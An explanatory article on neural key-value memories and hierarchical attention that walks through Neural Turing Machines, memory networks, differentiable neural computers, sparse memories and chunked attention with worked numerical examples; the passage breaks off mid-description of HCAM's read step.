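# Key-value memory and hierarchical attention in neural networks: how agents retrieve distant observations and reason over them

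## What a neural memory is, and why agents need one

A neural memory is a store of information that a neural network writes to and reads from while it works on a task, separate from the weights it learned in training. In a key-value memory, each entry has a key, used to find the entry, and a value, which holds the content. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) compare this to a book with an index. The index helps a reader find a subject but doesn't contain its meaning, which is in the text on the page.

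Researchers have used such memories to answer questions about stories, model long texts and control agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe an environment and choose actions in it. An agent's action often depends on an observation it made much earlier.

### Partial observability

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, built a task that shows the difficulty. The agent stands in a simulated room, facing three boxes that each hold an object. One object pops up and drops back out of sight several times, and then, sometimes after a delay, the next does the same. The lids then close, leaving the boxes looking identical. The agent has to turn away from them before it receives an instruction to go to the box with a particular object. It earns a reward if it chooses the correct box.

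When the agent turns around again, it sees three identical boxes, and the picture is the same whichever box holds the object. A rule that chooses an action using only the current picture and the instruction can do no better than a one-in-three guess. This problem is called partial observability, which means that the state of the environment includes facts, such as the contents of a box, that the current observation leaves out.

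*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal version. If the agent could see the full state, its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) could depend on that state alone. Under partial observability, the policy depends on the whole history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), and is written π(aₜ | hₜ). In principle the agent could track the probability of every possible state and update it after each observation, but this is intractable for most environments. Agents instead learn a summary of the history, mₜ = f(hₜ), and act on it.

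In the box task the instruction comes last, so the agent cannot know in advance which object will matter. It has to remember all three pairings of object and box through the delays and the turn, though it can forget the colour of the walls. If an object moved to another box while the agent watched, the summary would also have to replace the old pairing with the new one. Shchendrigin and colleagues call keeping information "retention" and replacing it "rewriting", and they point out that most existing tests measure only retention.

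### Training, and the fixed-size state of a recurrent network

A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It turns an image or a word into a vector and combines that vector with its weights to produce further vectors, until the last one gives an answer or a probability for each action. Two operations, the dot product and softmax, are especially important for memory. The dot product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results, so (2, 1) · (1, 0) = 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. For vectors of similar length, it is largest when they point the same way, so it is a convenient measure of how well they match. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

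Training usually works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is, the gradient shows how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In supervised learning, the loss compares the output with a known correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives points, called reward, instead of correct answers, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, compare learning from reward to the children's game of hot or cold.

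An episode is one run of a task, and designers usually wipe the agent's memory when the episode ends. In the box task, the agent receives a single reward at the end of the episode. From that reward, it has to learn both to store the right box's contents and, much later, to walk to that box. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action or observation led to the reward.

Meta-learning trains a network across many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Suppose every episode brings new objects with new invented names. The weights cannot hold the names, since these change each time, but they can hold a learned procedure for storing each name with its object and looking it up later.

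A recurrent network summarizes the past in one fixed-length vector, its state, which it updates at every step. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over long delays because the gradient has to travel back through every step between the outcome and the observation that mattered. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 steps.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, eases this by adding to a stored quantity instead of recomputing it, as a plain network would. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) reduces the idea to one equation, x(t+1) = x(t) + g(context) · i(t), where x is the stored quantity, i is the input and g is a gate that depends on context. While the gate is zero, x does not change.

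The state still has a fixed size, however much happens in the episode. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) argue in *Memory Networks* that it is typically too small, and not compartmentalised enough, to keep facts accurately. For three objects in three boxes, size alone can hardly be the obstacle, since the pairings contain very little information. The lack of compartments is a bigger problem, because the pairings share one vector with everything else the agent is tracking, and training has to find gate settings that protect them from every later update.

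### The transformer's window and Transformer-XL's cache

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network without a recurrent state. It keeps a separate vector for each position in a sequence and compares positions directly, an operation called attention. Attention connects two positions in one step, whereas in a recurrent network a signal between positions n steps apart passes through n updates. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence's length, so designers limit the span the network can attend to, called its attention window. A plain transformer cannot access an observation that has dropped out of this window.

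*Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) softens the cut-off by dividing a sequence into segments and caching the previous segment's activations, the intermediate vectors that the network computed for it. Positions in the new segment attend to the cached vectors as well as to those of their own segment. Each layer extends the reach by about one segment, so a network with 4 layers and segments of 100 steps can in principle use information from roughly 400 steps back. On text, Dai and colleagues measured dependencies 80 per cent longer than those of recurrent networks and 450 per cent longer than those of ordinary transformers.

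The reach is still finite. According to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), Transformer-XL discards the activations of older segments, so their information survives only if the next segment's vectors encoded it. Training also stops the gradient at the edge of the cache, so an error in the current segment cannot correct how the network encoded the earlier one. This matters a lot when the only learning signal arrives at the end of an episode.

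### One read of a key-value memory

An external memory consists of slots, each with a key and a value. The controller, the part of the network that uses the memory, issues a query, which is a vector to compare with the keys. Suppose the agent in the box task filled three slots while it watched, encoding the objects as keys and the boxes as values. Given the instruction to find the duck, the controller issues the query (2, 1).

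| Slot | Key | Match with query (dot product) | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0, 0), left box |
| Ball | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1, 0), middle box |
| Cup | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0, 1), right box |

The weights come from e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.11; dividing each by that total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result of the read is the average of the values under these weights:

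0.67 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.67, 0.24, 0.09)

The later layers of the network receive a vector that points mostly to the left box. The model in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) reads its memory in the same way, using a dot product, a softmax and a weighted sum. The transformer does too, but it first divides each score by the square root of the key's dimension so that high-dimensional keys do not produce extreme scores.

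The network blends in the wrong boxes, instead of taking only the best match, so that gradient descent can train it. If a small change to the weights raises the duck's score from 2 to 2.1, its share rises from 0.67 to 0.69 and the answer gets slightly better, so the gradient reflects the improvement. With a winner-takes-all read, which returns only the best match, the same change would leave the answer unchanged and the gradient would be zero. Weston and colleagues did use a winner-takes-all read in 2014, and they needed training data that marked which stored sentences supported each answer.

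Blending dilutes the best match more as the memory grows. A network can learn to sharpen its reads by widening the gaps between scores. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, for example, the duck would get 0.95 of the weight. But if the duck's score stays at 2 and a thousand other slots all score 0, its share falls below one per cent, although it is still the best match by a wide margin. This problem affects agents that store every moment of a long episode, and it is one reason to search in stages, first for the right stretch of the past and then within it.

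The memory computes a key and a value from the same observation using different learned weights, so the duck's key doesn't have to encode anything about the left box. Gershman and colleagues argue that this separation lets a system make its keys easy to tell apart and its values faithful to the content, whereas a memory that uses a single vector for both has to compromise.

### Four places to keep information

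A network can hold information in its weights, a recurrent state, its context window (the input it can attend to) or an external store.

| Place | When the content changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | During training | Slow and costly to change; usually frozen during an episode |
| Recurrent state | At every step | Fixed size; new input competes with old |
| Context window | As steps enter and leave | Cost rises with length; old steps drop out |
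| External store | When the controller writes | The controller must choose what to write and then find it again |

In the box task, the weights can store the skill of turning around and walking to a box, but not the duck's position in the current episode. Weston and colleagues make the same division in their network, which keeps storing new memories at test time while its parameters stay fixed.

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains, language models and agents, divides a language model's memory into its weights, its context window and an external store. It argues that the external store is still useful even when the context window holds millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), because long inputs still take a lot of computation and models tend to overlook material in the middle. External stores also have problems, including search delays and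 irrelevant results.

These places overlap more than the table suggests. Attention over a context window is a key-value read, with one slot for each position. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) describes a large key-value table whose keys and values are all trainable parameters, so the table is part of the model's weights. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as its initial weights plus a key-value memory, with past training inputs as the keys and the error signals they produced as the values. "Key-value" describes how entries are looked up, so anyone making a claim about key-value memory also needs to specify where the entries are stored and when they can change.

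### From 2014 to 2026

Kohonen's much older correlation matrix memory already linked keys to values, but the current line of work starts in 2014. Weston and colleagues posted *Memory Networks* that October, and the same year Graves and colleagues joined a controller to a memory matrix that it read and wrote by soft weighting, so gradient descent could train the whole system. In 2015, Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the need for marked supporting sentences and let the network read its memory several times before answering. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016) defined each slot as a separate key vector and value vector, and the differentiable neural computer of October 2016 added links that record the order of writing and a way to free used locations. The transformer made the key-value read its central operation in 2017, and Transformer-XL extended how far back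 the model could read in 2019. In 2021, Lampinen and colleagues gave agents a memory that stores the past in chunks and searches it in two stages. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) passes a small set of memory vectors from one segment to the next, while Memorizing Transformers, also from 2022, cache the key-value pairs of many earlier segments, as *UniMem* (2024) recounts. By the time of the survey by Liang and colleagues in December 2025, agents built on language models kept external memories of plain text, graphs and executable code. Work from 2026 has turned to what a memory should keep. Shchendrigin and colleagues test whether agents can replace outdated information, and *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* (2026) trains an agent with limited long-term storage to decide whether to keep or drop each recent item.

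### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical results can establish how much a memory of a given size could hold, or how many steps of inference a design allows, but not whether gradient descent will find weights that achieve this. Supervised tests can help check whether it does. Because the network is trained on correct answers, a failure is less likely to come from a lack of feedback. However, many of these tests use small artificial worlds.

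Tests with acting agents are more demanding, because the agent has to learn what to store from reward alone, and they are easier to misread. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* that an agent can appear to have long-term memory when the task offers a shortcut or the relevant event is still within its context. They propose measuring the gap between event and decision and comparing it with the number of past steps the agent can process at once. If an event begins at step 10 and lasts 5 steps, and the decision that depends on it falls at step 100, their formula gives a gap of 100 − 10 − 5 + 1 = 86. An agent with a window of 128 steps can attend to the event directly, so its success shows only short-term memory in their sense. An agent with a window of 64 steps has to carry the information some other way, so the same score can be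 evidence of long-term memory. Cherepanov and colleagues also distinguish recall within an episode from the transfer of skills across episodes or environments, which many meta-learning papers also call memory.

Ablations, in which researchers remove or alter one component and repeat the test, come closest to showing that the memory itself causes a gain, rather than a larger network or an extra training signal. Evidence from large language models and the agents built on them is most relevant to systems in use, but these systems differ in training data, size and prompting as well as in memory, so it is harder to tell which difference led to a better score.

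## How a network reads and writes a key-value memory

In the box task, the agent found the duck by comparing one query with three keys. The Neural Turing Machine, which Graves and colleagues introduced in 2014, compares a query with each of N memory slots and can also write to them. Its slots have no separate keys, so the network compares the query with a slot's entire contents and returns those same contents. The query therefore works as a partial copy of the vector the controller needs.

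### Finding a slot by its content

At each step the controller emits a query q (which Graves and colleagues call a key) and a positive number β, the key strength. The memory scores each slot M(i) by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(q, M(i)) = q · M(i) / (|q| |M(i)|)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on direction, so a slot cannot win just by containing large numbers. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the read r is the weighted average of the slots:

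w(i) = exp(β cos(q, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β cos(q, M(j)))

r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

Without β, every read would be blurred, because no slot could have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. The query (2, 1) from the box task has cosines of 0.89, 0.45 and 0 with the keys for the duck, the ball and the cup. With β = 1 the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, but with β = 10 the duck's weight rises to 0.99. The controller outputs a new β at every step, so it can learn to make some reads sharp and others broad.

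Raising β gives the best match more weight, but if β is bounded, that weight still becomes diluted as the memory grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all scores stay within fixed bounds, every item's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n increases. For example, with β = 10, if one slot matches the query perfectly and all the others have a cosine of 0 with the query, the matching slot gets 96 per cent of the weight in a memory of 1,000 slots but only about 2 per cent in a memory of a million.

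### Stepping to the next slot

Content lookup works when the controller knows part of what it is looking for. To replay a sequence, it is easier to move from each slot to its neighbour, and the Neural Turing Machine has a second mechanism for this. A gate g between 0 and 1 mixes the content weighting with the weighting from the previous step:

w′ = g · w(content) + (1 − g) · w(previous)

The controller then outputs the shares of this weighting that should move back one slot, stay, or move forward one slot. If the shares are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a weighting on a single slot spreads over three, and repeated shifts spread it further. To counter this, the network raises each weight to a power γ ≥ 1 and rescales the results to sum to one. With γ = 2, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

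Graves and colleagues found that a trained network combined the two mechanisms. The network received a list of items, each made of three binary vectors, then received one of them again and had to output the item that had followed it in the list. At the end of each item, the controller wrote a summary of it to a single slot. When an item was repeated, the controller computed the same summary again, used it to find the slot by content, and moved one slot forward to reach the start of the next item.

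Designers still use this scheme. *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026) describes a model with the same cosine lookup and three-way shift. The *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) is closer to ordinary computer memory because its keys are the slots' addresses. A whole-number address returns the content of one slot almost exactly, while a fractional address returns a blend of several.

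### Erasing and adding

A write also uses a weighting over the slots. The controller emits an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. The memory then changes every slot according to its weight, where ∘ means multiplication position by position:

M(i) ← M(i) ∘ (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

Suppose three entries in the duck's slot record its box as (0, 1, 0), the middle one, and the duck then moves to the left box. For these entries, the controller must output an erase vector close to (1, 1, 1) and the add vector (1, 0, 0). If the duck's slot has a weight of 1, the new location replaces the old one. A 0 in the erase vector protects the matching entry from erasure, so the controller can change one part of a slot and leave the rest alone.

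A blurred write does more lasting harm than a blurred read. If a write gives the duck's slot a weight of 0.9 and the cup's slot, which holds (0, 0, 1), a weight of 0.1, the duck's record becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the cup's becomes (0.1, 0, 0.9). Every later read of the cup will include this error. After ten such stray writes, only about 35 per cent of the cup's original record would remain.

### Reading twice

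The end-to-end memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues has a simpler memory. It stores each sentence of a story in its own slot and never overwrites it. Two learned matrices turn sentence i into a key mᵢ and a value cᵢ, and a third turns the question into a query u. One hop consists of a read followed by a change to the query:

pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ)

o = Σᵢ pᵢ cᵢ

u′ = u + o

In one variant, a learned matrix H multiplies the old query before the addition, giving u′ = Hu + o. The network in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, by Miller, Fisch and colleagues, multiplies the whole sum by a learned matrix R instead:

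q′ = R(q + o)

A small example shows why a second read is useful. The memory holds four sentences: "the coin is in the bag", "the bag is in the kitchen", "the ring is in the box" and "the box is in the garden". The question is "where is the coin?" The answer is in the second sentence, which doesn't mention a coin.

Let each key encode the thing and each value encode the place. An exact match between query and key scores 5, and different words score 0. The first read therefore has scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0. Since e⁵ ≈ 148.4, the coin sentence gets 148.4 / 151.4 = 0.98 of the weight, and the others get 0.007 each. The result is

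o = 0.98 bag + 0.007 kitchen + 0.007 box + 0.007 garden

Suppose R has learned to turn a place that the memory returned into a thing to look up, and to remove the coin from the query. The new query is then mostly "bag". It scores 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 with the key of "the bag is in the kitchen", and the second read puts 0.98 of its weight on that sentence and returns "kitchen". If R had left the coin in the query, the second read would have put 0.52 of its weight on the coin sentence and 0.47 on the bag sentence.

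Now suppose training has given "coin" and "ring" similar vectors, so the question scores 5 with the coin sentence and 4.5 with the ring sentence. The first read returns 0.62 bag and 0.37 box. The second query scores 3.1 with "the bag is in the kitchen" and 1.9 with "the box is in the garden".

| Sentence | Clear case: first read | Clear case: second read | Blurred case: first read | Blurred case: second read |
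|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in the bag | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| The bag is in the kitchen | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| The ring is in the box | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| The box is in the garden | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The garden now gets 21 per cent of the weight. This error comes entirely from the mixed query, since the keys for "bag" and "box" are correct. The mixture also lowers the best match from 4.9 to 3.1, so the irrelevant sentences get more weight.

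A read that returned only the best match would have avoided this, because 5 is higher than 4.5. But if a little noise had raised the ring's score to 5.1, the same read would have returned "box" alone, and the second read would have given the garden as the answer with no sign of uncertainty. Gershman and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which taking the maximum is ideal without noise but can turn small disturbances into large errors.

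Sukhbaatar and colleagues published the attention weights of a trained network on a similar story. John drops the milk, picks it up again and moves to the hallway, while two other people walk about. Asked where the milk is, the network put 0.88 of its first read on the sentence in which John takes the milk, and 1.00 of its second read on the same sentence. It put all of its third read on the sentence in which John moves to the hallway, which gave the right answer. The second hop sharpened the first read instead of finding a new fact, so a network can use more hops than the number of facts it combines.

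The story also depends on the order of events, which the words alone do not show. The network therefore adds a learned vector to each sentence's key and value to encode the sentence's position, counted back from the question. It can then learn to give recent sentences more weight, although the outdated ones stay in memory.

### Why keys and values are separate

The coin example would have gone wrong if each sentence had a single vector for both matching and output, because that vector would have to encode the coin and the bag together. The second query, "bag", would match "the coin is in the bag" just as well as "the bag is in the kitchen", and the read would split evenly between them. With separate vectors, "bag" is in the value of the first sentence and the key of the second, so the query matches only the second.

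Cosine similarity creates another difficulty when a slot has only one vector, as in the Neural Turing Machine, because the vector's length depends partly on the data to be retrieved, which the query does not contain. Suppose the first two numbers in a slot are a tag and the third is data, and the controller searches for the tag (1, 0) with the query (1, 0, 0). The slot (1, 0, 3) has the right tag, but its cosine similarity to the query is only 0.32 because the data makes the vector longer. The slot (1, 1, 0) scores higher, at 0.71, even though it has the wrong tag.

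Csordás and Schmidhuber found this fault in the differentiable neural computer, which has the same kind of lookup (*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*, 2019). In their version, the controller also outputs a mask, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies both the query and the slots before the comparison. With the mask (1, 1, 0), the right slot in the example scores 1 and the wrong one still scores 0.71.

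A mask lets the division between key and value change from one read to the next. Csordás and Schmidhuber trained a network on words made of two halves. It had to retrieve the second half given the first, and then the reverse. The learned mask changed with the direction of retrieval, and the two masks were nearly complementary. A memory with fixed keys would have to store each word twice to support retrieval in both directions.

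### The Key-Value Memory Network and WikiMovies

Miller and colleagues let the designer choose different text for the key and the value. Each memory slot is a pair (kᵢ, vᵢ), and the network answers a question x in three stages.

First, an index preselects the slots whose keys share at least one word with the question, ignoring words that occur 1,000 times or more. The later stages use only these slots, which saves a great deal of computation when the memory is large.

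Addressing gives each remaining slot a weight:

pᵢ = softmax(AΦ_X(x) · AΦ_K(kᵢ))

The functions Φ turn a text into a long list of features, such as which words it contains, and the learned matrix A turns that list into a shorter vector.

Reading returns the weighted sum of the values:

o = Σᵢ pᵢ AΦ_V(vᵢ)

The first query is q = AΦ_X(x). After reading the result o from memory, the network forms a new query, q₂ = R₁(q + o), and addresses and reads the memory again. It repeats this process, using a different matrix Rⱼ after each hop. After the last hop, it compares the final query with every candidate answer and chooses the best match.

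The network does not repeat the preselection, which could seriously limit it on questions that need several facts. "Where is the coin?" shares only "is" and "the" with the other three sentences, and these are the kind of common words that the index ignores. The preselection would therefore leave out the sentence about the bag and the kitchen, and the second hop could not retrieve it.

Setting kᵢ = vᵢ and using the same features for both recovers the older model. If mᵢ stands for AΦ(kᵢ), the equations become pᵢ = softmax(q · mᵢ) and o = Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢ, so the network matches and returns the same vectors. If R is also the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the update is q + o, as in the end-to-end network. The remaining difference is that Sukhbaatar and colleagues use separate matrices for matching and output. Their network can therefore give one sentence two different vectors, but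 it cannot match one text and return another.

To test the design, Miller and colleagues built WikiMovies, a set of about 100,000 questions about films. The network could draw its answers from a knowledge base of hand-entered facts, from facts that software had extracted from Wikipedia, or from the opening sections of about 17,000 Wikipedia articles. Every question was meant to be answerable from both the knowledge base and the articles. In the knowledge-base version, each key holds a subject and a relation, such as "Blade Runner, directed by", and the value holds the object, "Ridley Scott". The memory also stores each fact in reverse so that the network can answer questions about what Scott directed.

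| Source of answers | Question matched directly to answers, without the source | Memory Network | Key-Value Memory Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | 54.4% | 78.5% | 93.9% |
| Extracted facts | 54.4% | 63.4% | 68.3% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.4% | 69.9% | 76.2% |

The percentages give the share of questions for which the model's first answer was correct. Separating keys from values removed almost three-quarters of the Memory Network's errors with the knowledge base and about a fifth with raw text. The comparison is reasonably fair, since Miller and colleagues tuned both models and gave the Memory Network the key and value joined in one slot. However, a model that read nothing answered 54.4 per cent of the questions correctly, so only part of each score is evidence of successful reading.

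Miller and colleagues cut each article into seven-word windows because running text is not divided into subjects, relations and objects. They kept only the windows with an entity, such as a film or a person, at the centre. The key is the whole window, and the value is the entity at its centre. For example, a window around "Ridley Scott" might include "film directed by", which matches a question about a director, while the value is just the name. The whole window helps with matching because it contains the context of the answer, but returning all of it would mix that context into the answer.

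The choice of encoding had a large effect. On the questions set aside for tuning, the network scored 52.4 per cent when a whole sentence was both key and value, and 66.8 per cent with the window encoding. The window encoding both shortened the passages and separated keys from values, so some of the gain may come from the shorter passages. Adding slots that return the article's title raised the score to 74.1 per cent, because the answer to a question about a film is often the title of the article. Encoding the centre word differently from the words around it raised it to 76.9 per cent. The test score of 76.2 per cent comes from this last version, with two hops.

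Miller and colleagues also turned the knowledge base's facts back into simple sentences, using one fixed phrase for each relation. Accuracy fell from 93.9 to 82.9 per cent, although the facts were the same. Much of the network's success with the knowledge base therefore came from the designers' prior decisions about what to put in the key and the value.

The results were similar on WikiQA, a smaller set of questions where a system must pick the Wikipedia sentence that contains the answer. With windows as keys and whole sentences as values, the network reached a mean average precision (a measure of how high the right sentences rank) of 0.707, compared with 0.517 for the Memory Network and 0.706 for the best earlier system.

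### Allocating, freeing and linking slots

Both question-answering networks start with a full memory. An agent has to fill its own memory as it acts, and it may run out of slots. The Neural Turing Machine can write to memory, but *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) lists several weaknesses. The machine cannot stop new blocks of data from overlapping with old ones, it cannot release a slot for reuse, and it loses the order of events whenever the write position jumps. The paper's differentiable neural computer keeps the cosine lookup and the erase-and-add write, but replaces the shifts to neighbouring slots with three new mechanisms.

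The memory tracks the usage of each slot as a number between 0 and 1. Writing to a slot raises its usage. After a read, the controller can lower it again through a free gate f. With one read head, the update is

u ← (u + w(write) − u ∘ w(write)) ∘ (1 − f w(read))

If a slot has a usage of 1 and the controller reads it with a weight of 0.95 while the free gate is fully open, its usage falls to 0.05.

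To find room for something new, the memory sorts its slots from least to most used. Each slot's allocation weight is its unused fraction multiplied by the usages of all the slots before it in the list. For usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 0.9, then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and finally 0. An allocation gate mixes these weights with those from a content lookup, so the controller can either write to a fresh slot or update an existing one. In the box task, a new object would need a fresh slot, and an object that had moved would need an update. A separate write gate can block writing altogether, which protects the memory during a long delay.

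Graves and colleagues tested whether a network learns to use this mechanism. They had it copy ten sequences, one after another, totaling 50 vectors, with only ten memory slots. The trained network opened the free gate while it read each sequence back, then wrote the next sequence into the released slots. Allocation doesn't depend on the number of slots, so they could also train a network with 256 slots and run it with a different number.

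The third addition is a link matrix L, which records the order of writes. The entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if the controller wrote to slot i directly after slot j. If it wrote to slots 4, 9 and 2 in that order, multiplying a read weighting on slot 4 by L moves the weighting to slot 9, and multiplying again moves it to slot 2. Multiplying by the transpose of L, which swaps its rows and columns, moves the weighting backwards. Steps without a write leave the links unchanged. At every read, the controller emits three shares that determine how much the read relies on content, on the forward links and on the backward links.

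Graves and colleagues tested a network on a map of the London Underground, and it used both kinds of read together. It first stored each connection in its own slot, as a starting station, a line and a destination, and then stored the instructions for a journey. One read head followed the forward links to recover the instructions in order. The other looked up the current station and line with the destination left blank, and found the slot that contained the destination. That destination became the starting station for the next lookup, as the bag did in the coin example.

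Csordás and Schmidhuber point out that when the mechanism frees a slot, it lowers the slot's usage but leaves its contents in place, so a content lookup can still find the old entry. For example, a network that marks the start of every sequence with the same tag may find the start of an earlier sequence instead of the current one. The researchers fix this by fading out a slot's contents along with its usage.

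Links also blur whenever a write touches more than one slot, because the link matrix mixes up the slots' order. Each step along the links multiplies the error. If every step keeps 90 per cent of the weight on the right slot, only about 35 per cent is left after ten steps. In one trained network, Csordás and Schmidhuber saw the links become so blurred that the controller relied on content lookup alone. Sharpening the links at each read helped the network repeat long sequences but made it worse at finding the item that follows a given one. Their changes, which also included masking and erasure, cut the mean error by 43 per cent on bAbI, a set of questions about short artificial stories.

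### The cost of soft reading

All these networks compute a weight for every candidate slot at every read, even when nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the computation per read grows in proportion to the number of slots. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) found that a Neural Turing Machine with a million slots took 12 seconds to run a single step forward through the network and back again for training.

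Training also needs space, because a straightforward program has to keep a copy of the whole memory from every step to work out how an early write affected a late answer. Over 100 steps, Rae and colleagues found that this took about 30 mebibytes with 64 slots and more than 29 gibibytes with 64,000. The differentiable neural computer's links take even more space, because L has an entry for every pair of slots. Graves and colleagues needed at most 512 slots, which gives L about 262,000 entries, but a million slots would give it a trillion. They found that keeping only the few strongest links for each slot worked equally well.

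The gradient passes back through every memory access. In the coin example, the gradient from an error in the final answer passes through the second read, the matrix R and the first read before it can correct the vectors for "coin" and "ring". The gradient that reaches a value is proportional to the value's weight in the read, so a slot with a weight of 0.001 receives a thousandth of what it would receive with a weight of 1. Very sharp reads bring back the problem of the winner-takes-all read, because once a wrong slot has nearly all the weight, the gradient does little to shift weight to other slots.

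Training these memories took some care. Results on some tasks varied so much between runs that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each network ten times and kept the one with the lowest training error. They also tried leaving out the softmax in the memory layers at the start of training, which reduced the error on one task from over 50 per cent to under 2. In all their experiments with the differentiable neural computer except the story questions, Graves and colleagues had to start with easy problems and gradually make them harder.

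Rae and colleagues reduced the time and space needed by reading and writing only a few slots at each step. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had warned in 2015 that smooth lookups might not scale to larger memories, and planned to try hashing or attention at several scales.

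## How hierarchical attention finds a distant event

Rae and colleagues designed the Sparse Access Memory to make soft reading more efficient. It reads only the K slots that best match the query, typically four or eight, and gives the rest a weight of zero. In a sharp read, those remaining slots would have weights close to zero anyway, so leaving them out barely changes the result.

Scoring every slot to find the best K would still take time proportional to the size of the memory. The memory therefore keeps an index that groups similar vectors, in the branches of a search tree or in buckets, and compares the query only with slots in nearby groups. The search time then grows with the logarithm of the number of slots, though the index can miss a good match. Writing is also sparse. The controller can add to the slots it has just read, or clear the least recently used slot and write there.

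Sparse writes also save space in training. Each step changes only a few slots, so the program can record the changes and undo them one by one during the backward pass, instead of copying the whole memory at every step. With 64,000 slots, a run of 100 steps used 7.8 mebibytes on top of the memory itself, compared with 29 gibibytes for the Neural Turing Machine. With a million slots, a forward and backward pass took 7 milliseconds, compared with the Neural Turing Machine's 12 seconds.

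Slots outside the best K receive no gradient, which could have slowed learning. Rae and colleagues tested this by comparing the sparse design with a version that reads every slot. The sparse version learned to copy sequences about as quickly, and learned faster to sort items and to recall the partner of a given item. On the bAbI questions, its mean error over 15 runs was 11.5 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for the full version. Both figures varied by about 6 points between runs, so any harm from sparse reading was small relative to that variation. A sparse version of the differentiable neural computer halved the original's mean error, from 12.8 to 6.4 per cent.

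The main benefit is capacity. With the same amount of hardware memory, Rae and colleagues could give the sparse model two million slots but the full models, which read every slot, only 64. After training on recall sequences of up to 10,000 items, the sparse model still did much better than chance on sequences of 200,000. In a test with handwritten characters whose labels changed in every episode, its error rate with 100 characters was about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for the full models.

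### Searching grouped slots

A sparse memory reads fewer slots and uses a faster search to find them. In *Hierarchical Memory Networks*, Chandar, Ahn and colleagues (2016) measured the effects of these two changes separately. Their network answers a question by choosing one of 108,442 stored facts, scoring each by its dot product with the query.

| Facts included in the softmax | Correct answers |
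|---|---|
| All facts | 59.5% |
| Exact best 10 | 62.2% |
| Exact best 1,000 | 59.6% |
| Shortcut: clusters of similar facts | 51.5% |
| Shortcut: hash buckets | 40.2% |
| Shortcut: search tree | 32.4% |

Using only the ten best matches improved accuracy. Chandar and colleagues suggest that a softmax over all the facts spreads the gradient too thinly. But finding the exact ten best matches takes as many comparisons as reading every fact. Approximate searches were about five times faster but considerably less accurate. In the best of them, the network compares the query with the centre of each cluster of facts and searches only the highest-scoring clusters. Including some randomly sampled clusters as well during training raised its accuracy to 53.1 per cent.

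An agent would find this harder. During training, the program always added the correct fact to the candidates, but an agent that learns from reward has no label for the right memory. The vectors for the facts also stayed fixed, as the shortcuts require, but an agent's vectors change as it learns to encode what it sees.

### Storing the past in chunks

Clusters group slots by similarity, so they can scatter the moments of a single event across the memory, which is a problem when the agent has to remember something that unfolded over time. In the ballet task of Lampinen and colleagues, the agent watches several dancers in turn, each performing a 16-step dance, and then has to go to the one who performed a particular dance. No single step identifies a dance. The clockwise and anticlockwise circles, for example, consist of the same moves, four in each of four directions, in a different order.

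Lampinen and colleagues' Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM) groups the past by time instead. Their agent uses a four-layer transformer with a short attention window, and each layer has its own memory, which works as follows:

1. At every step, the layer saves the vector that enters it.
2. Once it has saved C vectors, it stores them in order as a chunk. It also averages them to produce the chunk's summary key.
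3. To read, the layer takes its current vector x, which already includes information from the attention window, and rescales it to a standard range. A learned matrix Q turns it into a query, and the layer compares this with the summary keys S of all N chunks:

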